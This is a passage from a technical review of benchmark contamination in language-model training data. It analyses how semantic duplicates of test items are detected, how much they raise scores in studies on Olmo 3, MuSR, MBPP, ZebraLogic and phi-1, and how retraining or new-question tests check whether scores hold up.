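The number of duplicates depends heavily on how they are defined. Spiesberger and colleagues took 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs that had already passed as duplicates and had a language model sort them into seven forms. The table below adds up the percentages for these forms to show what share of the pairs would still count under narrower definitions. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

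| Broadest form that counts | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim restatement | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 25.2% | 21.5% |
| Translation into another human or programming language | 27.1% | 30.4% |
| Complementary problem, such as counting odd numbers instead of even ones | 28.7% | 34.5% |
| More general problem | 36.7% | 57.1% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 100% | 100% |

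Counting only restatements, paraphrases and translations as duplicates would leave about 310 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs. The share of test problems affected might fall less, because one problem can have several duplicates. The sorting model had to assign every pair to one of the seven forms and could not reject any, so false matches from the earlier steps probably ended up in the last row, which is the largest group for both benchmarks.

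Having the judge label how two questions are related is better than having it answer True or False. With labels such as "paraphrase", "changed numbers" and "more general", anyone can recount the pairs under a different definition without running the judge again. The True or False verdicts of Yang and colleagues don't allow this. Some of the MathInstruct items they print as rephrased are MATH test questions copied word for word, with a request to write a Python program added at the end. An n-gram filter could have caught many of these, so their count for MathInstruct overstates what string matching misses.

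### How often the judge is wrong

Spiesberger and colleagues checked their first judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 190 pairs they had labelled themselves. The judge labelled each pair ten times. The table shows how often it counted pairs of each kind as duplicates.

| Human label | Is it a duplicate? | CodeForces: judge said yes | MBPP: judge said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim restatement | yes | 100% | 100% (one pair) |
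| Same task in other words | yes | 100% | 96.5% |
| Test item is a special case of the training item ("subset") | yes | 69.6% | 83.5% |
| Training item solves only part of the test item | no | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Shared technique or insight only | no | 0% | not used |
| Unrelated | no | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge is reliable when both items state the same task. Its main weakness is "subset" pairs, in which a harder training problem contains the test problem. It missed 30.4% of these for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any group of non-duplicates.

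The CodeForces figures come from only 23 pairs per group. Seven misses out of 23 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 16% to 51%.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds, because the judge produces more false negatives than false positives. The true count could also be higher because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and gave the judge at most 100 matches per test item from each of five training datasets.

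False positives raise the duplicate count, and because real duplicates are rare here, even a low error rate could matter. Taking 100 matches from each of five datasets for each of the 468 CodeForces problems gives 234,000 pairs, of which 1,150, or about one in 200, were confirmed as duplicates. If the first judge wrongly accepted one in 200 of the remaining pairs, it would produce about as many false positives as there are confirmed duplicates. A test on 69 CodeForces non-duplicates is too small to rule out that error rate.

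Spiesberger and colleagues sent every pair that the first judge accepted to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, for a second judgment. Gemini received both problems and the first judge's reasoning, with a warning that the reasoning might be wrong. Its task was to judge whether the training problem supplies an important algorithmic insight for a major part of the test problem. Because the second judge receives only accepted pairs, it can remove false positives but can't recover duplicates that the first judge missed.

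The published error rates cover only the first judge, so it is uncertain how many false alarms survive both passes. Even a small number would raise the share of problems with at least one reported duplicate, since each problem has 500 chances of a false match. If one non-duplicate in 1,000 survived both passes, and these errors were spread evenly, about 39% of problems would have at least one false match (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The 75.9% figure for CodeForces is therefore a lower bound only if the combined false-alarm rate is well below one in 1,000. Results based on only the closest match are much less affected.

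Repeating the judgement also helps show which pairs are doubtful. Spiesberger and colleagues measured agreement across the ten runs with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.904 for MBPP. Much of the disagreement on CodeForces was between "exact" and "equivalent", which both count as duplicates. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a judge can make the same mistake in every run.

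A smaller model could make an inexpensive first filter, but a stronger judge would still have to check the pairs it accepts. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models on their judge's labels. The CodeForces model had a precision of 97.3% and a recall of 83.6% on a validation set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. It wrongly accepted three of the 384 non-duplicates. If only one pair in 200 were a duplicate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 35%.

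### Items that only resemble the benchmark

Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, proposes a detector for synthetic data that goes beyond paraphrases. It has four levels:

1. **Tokens.** Take the 20% of tokens in a test item that the trained model finds least likely, and average their log-probabilities. A high average suggests that the model has seen the text.
2. **Meaning.** Flag a synthetic item if its embedding is close to a test item, it falls into a cluster near the benchmark, and that cluster is unusually dense compared with ordinary training data. All three conditions must hold.
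3. **Reasoning.** Compare the written solution steps for their logical structure, individual steps and patterns of argument.
4. **Performance.** Compare the model's accuracy on the original test items with its average accuracy on five paraphrased versions.

The first and last levels examine the trained model, so a developer can't use them to clean data before training. The second level is the closest to a similarity search, but it could miss a single reworded test item with nothing else near it, because Mehta's clustering method needs at least five items close together to form a cluster.

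Mehta tested the detector on items from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval in four scenarios. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Conceptually similar items | Similar reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-word overlap | 0.925 | 0.400 | 0.165 | 0.210 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.520 | 0.695 | 0.490 | not given |
| LLM judge | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.550 | not given |
| Mehta's detector | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.755 | 0.650 |

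The paper's main result is an average improvement of 26.5 points on conceptually similar items, from a best baseline of 0.490 to 0.755. However, the LLM judge scored 0.550 on the same scenario, and the improvement over that score is 20.5 points. The comparison by benchmark also lists the same 0.490 baseline for MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, which would be a surprising coincidence for three such different tests.

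The other baseline scores are odd too. Identical texts have a cosine similarity of 1, so an embedding search should find every exact copy. Its F1 of 0.520 would then mean about two-thirds of its flags were false alarms, which suggests the threshold was much too low. The judge scored 0.780 on exact copies, but Yang and colleagues report an F1 of 1 for the same method on verbatim MMLU items. Either the baselines were poorly tuned or Mehta's non-duplicates were much harder than random pairs.

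The experiment's definition of contamination is a bigger problem than its baselines. Mehta made the conceptually similar items by prompting a model with topics, which produced similar types of maths problem and related programming tasks without direct paraphrases. Some may share a solution with a test item, but many probably share only a topic. The experiment counts all of them as contamination. An LLM judge therefore loses points when it correctly labels one as a different problem, so its score of 0.550 may reflect a narrower definition of contamination rather than poor detection.

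There is also little evidence that such items inflate scores the way duplicates can. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on close matches that were not duplicates, benchmark scores did not substantially improve. A detector like Mehta's could still help measure how closely a generator imitates a benchmark's topics and style. But a developer who deleted everything it flagged could lose a lot of ordinary practice material, especially if the generator's task was to write grade-school word problems.

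## How much duplicates raise scores

Researchers measure how many points duplicates add to a score by deliberately training one student model on duplicates of test items and comparing it with another trained without them. The results range from a loss to a gain of more than 70 points, depending on how many test items have duplicates, how often the duplicates appear in training and how closely they match the test items.

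### Training on a reworded test set

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which every test item has a reworded duplicate in the training data. They had a language model reword the items, trained Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the rewordings, and tested them on the original items. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on rewordings |
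|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |

Both CodeLlama models beat GPT-4, a far larger model, which scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. Models trained on the original test items scored 100% on all three benchmarks.

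Duplicates raised scores less when they differed more from the test item. The larger Llama 2 model scored 89.9% on MMLU when the rewordings kept the original answer options, and 85.9% when the options changed too, so part of the higher score probably came from recognising the right option. CodeLlama 13B scored 48.2% on HumanEval after training on versions of the tasks in C, a gain of 12 points instead of 45.

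These figures are an upper bound because every test item had a duplicate, the training set contained nothing else, and for MMLU the models trained on it 16 times. Test conditions also differed on MMLU and GSM8K, where prompts for the original models included five solved examples before each question and prompts for the trained models included none. Solved examples usually help, so this difference probably didn't exaggerate the gains.

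Accidental overlap affects only some of a benchmark's tasks. CodeAlpaca, for example, restates 12.8% of HumanEval. If accuracy on those tasks rose from 36.0% to 81.1% and the other tasks gained nothing, the overall score would rise by 0.128 × 45.1 = 5.8 points. But the other tasks may gain too, and Yang and colleagues could not test for that because their training set covered every task.

### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

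Spiesberger and colleagues started with the duplicates in a real training set, the data for Olmo 3. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems, using their broad definition and an LLM judge that makes some mistakes. The MBPP figure was still 99.6% when they sampled 100 texts at random from the most similar 0.1% of each dataset instead of looking only at the closest matches.

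MBPP duplicates appeared in all five datasets searched, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. CodeForces duplicates were most common in the main pretraining collection and in the supervised fine-tuning and preference training data. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, which fits the idea that many people write the same simple tasks independently.

Finding out what these duplicates did to Olmo 3's scores would take a second Olmo 3 trained without them. The closest thing to such a comparison involves ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which clues determine, for instance, who owns which pet. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of its puzzles in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Olmo 3's published ZebraLogic score after each stage of post-training was:

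- supervised fine-tuning: 18%
- preference training: 28.4%
- reinforcement learning: 32.9%

Spiesberger and colleagues think the last increase, of 4.5 points, probably came from training on the test puzzles. The training data contained copies of half the benchmark, so if the whole increase came from the copied puzzles, scores on those puzzles rose by about 9 points. Preference training raised the overall score more, by 10.4 points, although the researchers found no ZebraLogic duplicates in its data.

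### Training on half of a benchmark

For a controlled comparison, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, as follows:

1. Split a benchmark into two halves, the "seen" items and the "unseen" items.
2. Make exact or semantic duplicates of the seen items only.
3. Have a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, write a worked solution for each duplicate.
4. Fine-tune the student on the duplicates and solutions, going through them six times for MuSR and ten times for MBPP and ZebraLogic.
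5. Test the student on the original items in both halves, with eight attempts at each, and on a control benchmark.

The MuSR items are murder mysteries with two suspects. The benchmark's creators generated each story from a logic tree, an outline of the facts about each suspect. Spiesberger and colleagues made three kinds of duplicate by writing new stories from the same tree, from the tree with one suspicious fact changed, or from the tree with every branch about the innocent suspect replaced. The murderer and the reasoning needed to identify them stayed the same in all three.

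For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and had Claude write different Python solutions. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues, substituted categories (shapes for colours, for example) or combined these changes. For comparison, they also trained on the texts in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to each benchmark but not duplicates.

The table gives the change in percentage points from the student's starting score, which was 66.0% on MuSR, 46.4% on MBPP and 36.9% on ZebraLogic. The controls are TrueDetective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, HumanEval for MBPP and ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic.

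| Benchmark | Training data | Seen items | Unseen items | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | new story, same tree | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR | one branch changed | +19.7 | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| MuSR | all innocent branches changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| MuSR | close matches from fine-tuning data | – | +2.6 | −3.2 |
| MBPP | exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
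| MBPP | semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| MBPP | close matches from fine-tuning data | – | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic | shuffled and substituted | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | shuffled and paraphrased | +1.1 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| ZebraLogic | all three changes | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
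| ZebraLogic | close matches from fine-tuning data | – | −14.0 | – |

On MuSR, scores on both the seen and unseen halves rose to about 86% or more with every kind of duplicate. Even exact copies helped the unseen mysteries as much as the seen ones, so the student gained almost nothing from remembering particular mysteries and instead learned something that applies to the whole set. The raw scores understate the change because guessing between two suspects is right half the time. A student that solves a share k of the mysteries and guesses the rest scores 50 + 50k percent. By that formula, k rose from 32% to about 72%.

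On MBPP, exact copies raised scores on seen items by 16.6 points and on unseen items by only 2.4, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by similar amounts. Their 7.2-point gain on unseen items is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, but the true uncertainty is probably smaller because both scores come from similar or identical tasks.

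Duplicates can fail to raise scores, as they did on ZebraLogic. Three of the four kinds of semantic duplicate barely changed the scores, and combining all three changes lowered scores on both halves by almost nine points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that combining the changes made the puzzles and Claude's solutions too different from the originals.

The student's reinforcement learning data already contained about half of ZebraLogic, so the puzzles treated as unseen weren't new to it. Some of the 6.5-point gain on the unseen half could come from recovering what the student had learned earlier. MBPP has the same problem to a lesser degree, since every task had a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's data. Only MuSR, for which Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates, gives a reasonably clean comparison between seen and unseen items.

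### How narrow the gains are

On MuSR, scores clearly rose on unduplicated items too. Shallow generalisation also requires that the gain not extend to related benchmarks. This is much less certain, because the control benchmark, TrueDetective, was too hard for the student. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on it before training, and random guessing gives about 24%, so a student that had become somewhat better at detective reasoning might still have scored close to chance.

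The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, has a different weakness. It consists of school science questions, so a student model could improve at every kind of logic puzzle without improving on it.

HumanEval is the best of the three controls because, like MBPP, it tests short Python tasks. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the student's HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The evidence that gains are narrow comes from flat scores on the other two controls, which are less able to detect a broader gain. Spiesberger and colleagues call those flat scores weak evidence against transfer.

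The HumanEval gain may reflect real learning. Claude was instructed to solve each MBPP task in a new way and explain every line in a comment, so the student trained on several annotated solutions to each problem. Alternatively, some reworded MBPP tasks may also restate HumanEval tasks, since both benchmarks contain common beginner's exercises. In that case, HumanEval would not be a valid control.

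The choice of teacher also makes the MuSR result harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91.6% on the benchmark, and students scored about 86% to 87% after three passes through its solutions. When GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 84.0%, wrote the solutions instead, the students scored about 81% to 82%. In both cases the students scored a few points below their teacher, whichever kind of duplicate they trained on. Much of the gain may therefore come from copying how a stronger model works through a mystery. A student trained on the same duplicates might gain much less if the answers gave only the murderer's name.

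Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from the comparison with close matches that similarity of topic alone does not explain the gains, but the comparison does not settle the question. Even the closest texts to MuSR did not resemble its problems, so training on them tests whether loosely related text helps, not whether new murder mysteries would. For ZebraLogic, most of the close matches were much easier puzzles, and training on them lowered the student's score by 14 points. The MBPP comparison is more informative because Olmo 3's data contains many short programming tasks. Training on the close matches to MBPP raised the score by only 2.4 points.

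### A realistic dose

In the experiments above, the student trained on nothing but duplicates. To estimate how common duplicates are in practice, Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the 0.1% of training texts most similar to each MBPP task. The judge accepted 40% of the texts they sampled from this group. If there are no duplicates outside it, the rate for each task is

0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000.

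They call this figure conservative because the judge misses some duplicates and the search leaves out less similar texts. But it looks high when added up across tasks. The cleaned MBPP test set has 257 tasks, and 257 × 0.0004 is about 0.10, so about one training text in ten would have to duplicate an MBPP task, unless many texts duplicate several. That might be possible in instruction data full of Python exercises, but it is hard to believe of a large collection of web pages.

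The rate also reflects a broad definition of a duplicate. Only 30.4% of the MBPP pairs were restatements, paraphrases or translations. Counting only these would lower the rate to about 1.2 in 10,000.

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the rate of 4 in 10,000 to MuSR. They made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 seen mysteries, 500 in total, and trained three base models on three versions of a dataset with 10,000 examples:

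- **Clean:** 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples.
- **Semantic duplicates:** the same set, with the 500 duplicates in place of 500 ordinary examples.
- **Exact copies:** the same set, with four copies of each seen mystery in place of 500 ordinary examples.

The table shows accuracy on the unseen mysteries, in percent, after five and ten passes through the data.

| Student | Before training | Clean, 5 passes | Semantic duplicates, 5 passes | Clean, 10 passes | Semantic duplicates, 10 passes | Gap after 10 passes |
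|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

After ten passes, all three students scored 10 to 11 points higher on mysteries that had no duplicate in the training data. Each difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The Olmo result is the least convincing. After five passes, the student trained on duplicates scored slightly below the clean one. The clean student lost 6.4 points between the fifth and tenth passes, which accounts for more than half of the final gap. The duplicate-trained student's final score is only 5.0 points above the clean student's score after five passes.

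The two Qwen students don't have this problem, because their clean versions kept improving. After five passes, the gap was already 5.2 points for Qwen3 and 12.6 points for Qwen3.5. But the significance tests compare results across questions, not across repeated training runs. The fall in Olmo's clean score suggests that training can shift scores by several points for reasons unrelated to duplicates, so repeating the runs with different random seeds would make the estimates more reliable.

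The training data also contained more murder mysteries than 4 in 10,000, which is the rate for each mystery. With 125 mysteries duplicated at once, 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries, and the student went through 5,000 of them over ten passes. All three base models started at 50% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had a lot to learn from any solved mysteries. A model that could already solve most of them would gain less.

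The experiment also adds the duplicates during fine-tuning, when the training set is small. In a real model, many duplicates are scattered through a vast pretraining set, and their effect may be weaker or may fade during later training. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could differ but do not measure the difference.

### Leakage or learning the task

The student did not train on duplicates of the unseen mysteries, so its gain on them must have another cause. Subtracting that gain from the gain on seen mysteries gives a rough estimate of how much training on a mystery's duplicate raises the score on that mystery. The table shows both gains after ten passes, in points above the clean student.

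| Student | Semantic duplicates: seen | Semantic duplicates: unseen | Exact copies: seen | Exact copies: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 23.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 38.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 37.7 | 11.7 |

After training on exact copies of benchmark questions, models score 23 to 32 points higher on the questions they saw than on those they didn't. Qwen3.5 answered every seen mystery correctly but only 75% of the unseen ones, so it had clearly memorised the answers. With semantic duplicates, the difference is only 3 to 6 points, and most of the gain from training also appears on questions that had no duplicate.

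This limits what a developer can achieve by removing duplicated items from the score, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. For Qwen3, the gain over the whole benchmark was about 12 points, and leaving out the half the model had seen would reduce it only to 10.

Such a gain could come from what Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). The term means using knowledge of what a benchmark tests to prepare a model, with or without seeing the benchmark's items. Examples include adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They distinguish this from contamination and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

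They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of pretraining computation, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

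Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The difference in scores between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on a lot of similar data.

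This step alone doesn't separate practice from leakage. If the maths problems restate some GSM8K test items, every model received the same leaked items, which would also bring their scores closer together. A second experiment gives better evidence for multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the usual method compares the probability a model assigns to each answer, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no clear lead under this method, but they led by 11 to 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice.

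Both versions had the same questions and answers, so the newer models probably led because they were better at multiple choice, not because they knew more of the answers. On MMLU, the reverse change, removing the list of options, made their lead disappear. A model that had memorised questions together with their lettered options might also do better only in that format, but it would be surprising if this produced such similar leads on three different benchmarks.

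Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's training set before testing it, then compared how different benchmarks ranked the models. Average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Differences in preparation therefore seem to explain a good deal of the disagreement between benchmarks. However, giving every model the same preparation would not remove the advantage of a model that had already memorised test items.

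The gain on unseen MuSR items looks much more like practice than leakage. The seen and unseen mysteries come from the same benchmark, so a duplicate of a seen mystery gives the student practice on the same kind of story as the unseen ones. Training on new mysteries from the same source, with equally good solutions, should raise scores on the unseen items about as much. Spiesberger and colleagues did not train a student on such a set, so the size of that effect is still a prediction.

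The student may still have practised something quite specific. Spiesberger and colleagues made the duplicates with GPT-4, using the same examples and prompt templates as the benchmark's creators. A student could learn how these stories tend to describe a guilty suspect, which would help little with a mystery by a human author.

Training on model-written questions can produce a gain of this kind even if none of them duplicate benchmark questions. For example, training on 500 new generated mysteries in MuSR's format could raise a student model's score by a similar amount, and a search for semantic duplicates would correctly find none.

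## Testing whether the score holds up

A similarity search alone can't show why a student's score rose, so a developer also has to change the training data or the test and measure the score again. The developer can retrain the student without the training questions closest to the benchmark, or test it on new questions, altered versions of the benchmark questions, or another benchmark. In any of these tests, the score can also change for reasons unrelated to duplicates.

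### Removing close matches and retraining

Retraining is the most direct test, because the two students differ only in the questions that the developer removed. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for phi-1, Microsoft's small programming model, in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They first trained a 1.3-billion-parameter base model on filtered public code and on textbooks that GPT-3.5 wrote, and it scored 29% on HumanEval. Fine-tuning it on CodeExercises, 879,500 short Python exercises with solutions, also from GPT-3.5, raised the score to 50.6%.

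The exercises have the same format as HumanEval tasks, so leakage was an obvious worry. A check for shared runs of 13 words flagged four HumanEval tasks, all of them false alarms. The team then looked for matches with two other measures:

- **Embedding distance** is the straight-line distance between the embeddings of two programs. If both embeddings have length 1, a distance d corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2. One pair in the paper has a distance of 0.16, which is a cosine similarity of 0.987.
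- **Syntax-tree match rate** compares the structure of two programs, such as a loop inside a function, and ignores comments and variable names. A rate of 1 means the same structure.

At a match rate of 1, one HumanEval task is to find the two closest numbers in a list, and the matching exercise is to find the two closest holes on a line. At 0.96, the exercise is to find the average of the closest pair. At 0.9, the HumanEval task is to list all prefixes of a string, while the exercise is to increase each number in a list by the count of numbers after it. Both solutions at 0.9 append to a list inside a loop but have little else in common.

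Gunasekar and colleagues kept the embedding threshold fixed and lowered the required match rate from 0.95 to 0.8. They removed 42,500 exercises (5% of the set) at 0.95 and 354,000 (40%) at 0.8. They retrained phi-1 on what was left and compared it with StarCoder, an open code model about 12 times its size. In the table, a HumanEval task is "similar" if at least one exercise in the full set matches it.

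| Match rate | HumanEval tasks | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 similar | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 0.95 | 93 non-similar | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 0.95 | all 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| 0.90 | 93 similar | 63.4% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| 0.90 | 71 non-similar | 33.8% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| 0.90 | all 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| 0.85 | 106 similar | 62.3% | 52.8% | 47.2% |
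| 0.85 | 58 non-similar | 29.3% | 34.5% | 31.0% |
| 0.85 | all 164 | 50.6% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| 0.80 | 116 similar | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 0.80 | 48 non-similar | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| 0.80 | all 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

The retrained model beat StarCoder at every cut, and Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance. But its smallest lead was 74 tasks to 68. With 164 tasks, the standard error of a single score is about 3.9 points, so a lead of six tasks, or about 3.7 points, is weak evidence.

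The paper does not discuss where phi-1's lead over StarCoder comes from. Before pruning, phi-1 solved 15 more tasks, and almost all of that lead was on similar tasks. On non-similar tasks, the two models were never more than two tasks apart. After the heaviest pruning, phi-1 still led on similar tasks (52.6% to 45.7%) but trailed on non-similar ones (27.1% to 31.2%).

That reversal means little by itself. The gap is two tasks out of only 48 non-similar ones, and each score has a standard error of about 6.6 points. At the other three cuts, the retrained model was two or three tasks ahead on non-similar tasks. At most, the table supports the conclusion that the two models are about equally good at tasks unlike the exercises.

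A higher score on similar tasks doesn't prove leakage. StarCoder was not trained on CodeExercises, yet at the 0.95 threshold it solved 57.7% of the similar tasks and 29.0% of the others. The tasks that GPT-3.5 restates tend to be standard exercises, which are easier for every model. StarCoder may be an imperfect comparison, though, because it was trained on The Stack, a code collection in which Yang and colleagues found restatements of many HumanEval tasks.

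Comparing phi-1 with its own retrained versions avoids both problems. The versions retrained on pruned data solved 5 to 11 fewer of the similar tasks, depending on the cut, and between one fewer and five more of the non-similar tasks. The close matches therefore probably account for roughly 3 to 7 of phi-1's 50.6 points. This estimate is rough because scores seem to vary between training runs. Deleting exercises is unlikely to have taught the model five new tasks, so that gain suggests the size of the variation.

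Some of the drop in score may be unrelated to leakage, because the looser cuts also removed many ordinary exercises, such as the one on increasing numbers in a list. A developer can estimate this part of the drop by training another student with the same number of exercises removed at random, preferably from the same topics.

Conversely, if a score does not fall after pruning, the pruning may have missed the duplicates. Gunasekar and colleagues pruned only CodeExercises, so any duplicates in the textbooks or the public code stayed in the training data for every version of phi-1. Pruning also can't remove benchmark knowledge that a generator passes on without writing a similar question.

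### New questions

A student model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when it was trained. Gunasekar and colleagues had a separate team, with no access to CodeExercises or the final model, write 50 new problems in HumanEval's format. The team tried to make them unlike anything in real code or exercise books. One problem was to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other entry, drops small values and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 10, so partly correct programs earned some credit.

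| Model | Trained on CodeExercises | HumanEval | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | no | 13% | 19% |
| CodeGen 16B | no | 29% | 38% |
| Replit | no | 22% | 37% |
| StarCoder | no | 34% | 51% |
| phi-1-base | no | 29% | 37% |
| phi-1-small | yes | 45% | 45% |
| phi-1 | yes | 51% | 52% |

On the 50 new problems, phi-1 led StarCoder by one point, and StarCoder overtook phi-1-small. Gunasekar and colleagues nevertheless write that phi-1 again scored significantly higher than StarCoder and that the ranking matches HumanEval's. The five models without CodeExercises all scored 6 to 17 points higher on the new problems than on HumanEval, presumably helped by partial credit. The two models with CodeExercises gained at most one point, so their HumanEval scores are high relative to how well they handle unfamiliar problems.

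Fine-tuning on the exercises still taught phi-1 something useful. Its score on the new problems rose from 37% to 52%, which leaked HumanEval answers couldn't explain. Its HumanEval score rose by 22 points, but the difference between that and the 15-point gain on the new problems can't be taken as evidence of leakage, because the two tests use different scoring and the new problems are deliberately odd. StarCoder's HumanEval score depends on the prompt. The 34% here was measured without the extra prompt used to get 41.5% in the pruning comparison.

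Writing problems takes time, so many teams test on contests held after training. *Seirênes* (2026) presents a self-play method that adds distractions to competition problems, and reports results on two contests from February 2026, AIME and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, released in September 2024, rose from 5.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2026. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, released in August 2025, rose from 31.9% to 39.4% on HMMT 2026. Neither model's pretraining data could have included these problems, so the gains are good evidence of improved ability. They don't show how much of a gain on an older benchmark is genuine.

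The samples are small. AIME has 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to about four more problems solved. Developers often report the average of many attempts at each problem, which gives a steadier score. But as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, repeated attempts do not add independent problems. A student that happens to be good at this year's geometry questions will still look good after many attempts.

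For a student trained on generated questions, the contest must also be newer than the generator and any seed questions. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on a tool-using maths model, reports training 2024 base models and testing them on 2025 benchmarks, and concludes that contamination was impossible. The dates rule out leakage in pretraining, but a generator released after the benchmarks could still have reproduced their problems in the fine-tuning data. A benchmark's publication date can also mislead, because a new benchmark may consist of old problems.

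Searching the training data is still worthwhile when the test problems come from a recent contest. *Concise-9B* (2026) removed repeated problems from its test set, along with any that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, which left 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2026. A later check for shorter runs removed another 38 problems from its two main test sets, most of them MATH test problems that nearly duplicated training problems.

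Comparing scores on old and new contests is also difficult because the contests themselves differ. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a reasoning model with a training cut-off of July 2024 scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. The paper attributes the lower score to harder problems. The model finished its reasoning on only 36.7% of the 2025 problems, compared with 62.0% of the older ones, and every 2025 answer it finished was correct. Memorisation of the older problems could still have contributed to the gap, since a model may finish sooner on a problem it has partly memorised.

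Three models in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) also did better on problems from before their training cut-offs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.01 points higher on these problems, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.44 points higher and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 0.40 higher. Only 29 problems, a fifth of the set, were new to all three.

Sorting many models by date does not solve this. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried it with 12 models and 11 benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, but nine of the benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. In a larger set of 69 models, the few clean ones were old and weak. The estimated effect of exposure to GSM8K was positive with one method of averaging and negative with another.

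### Altered questions

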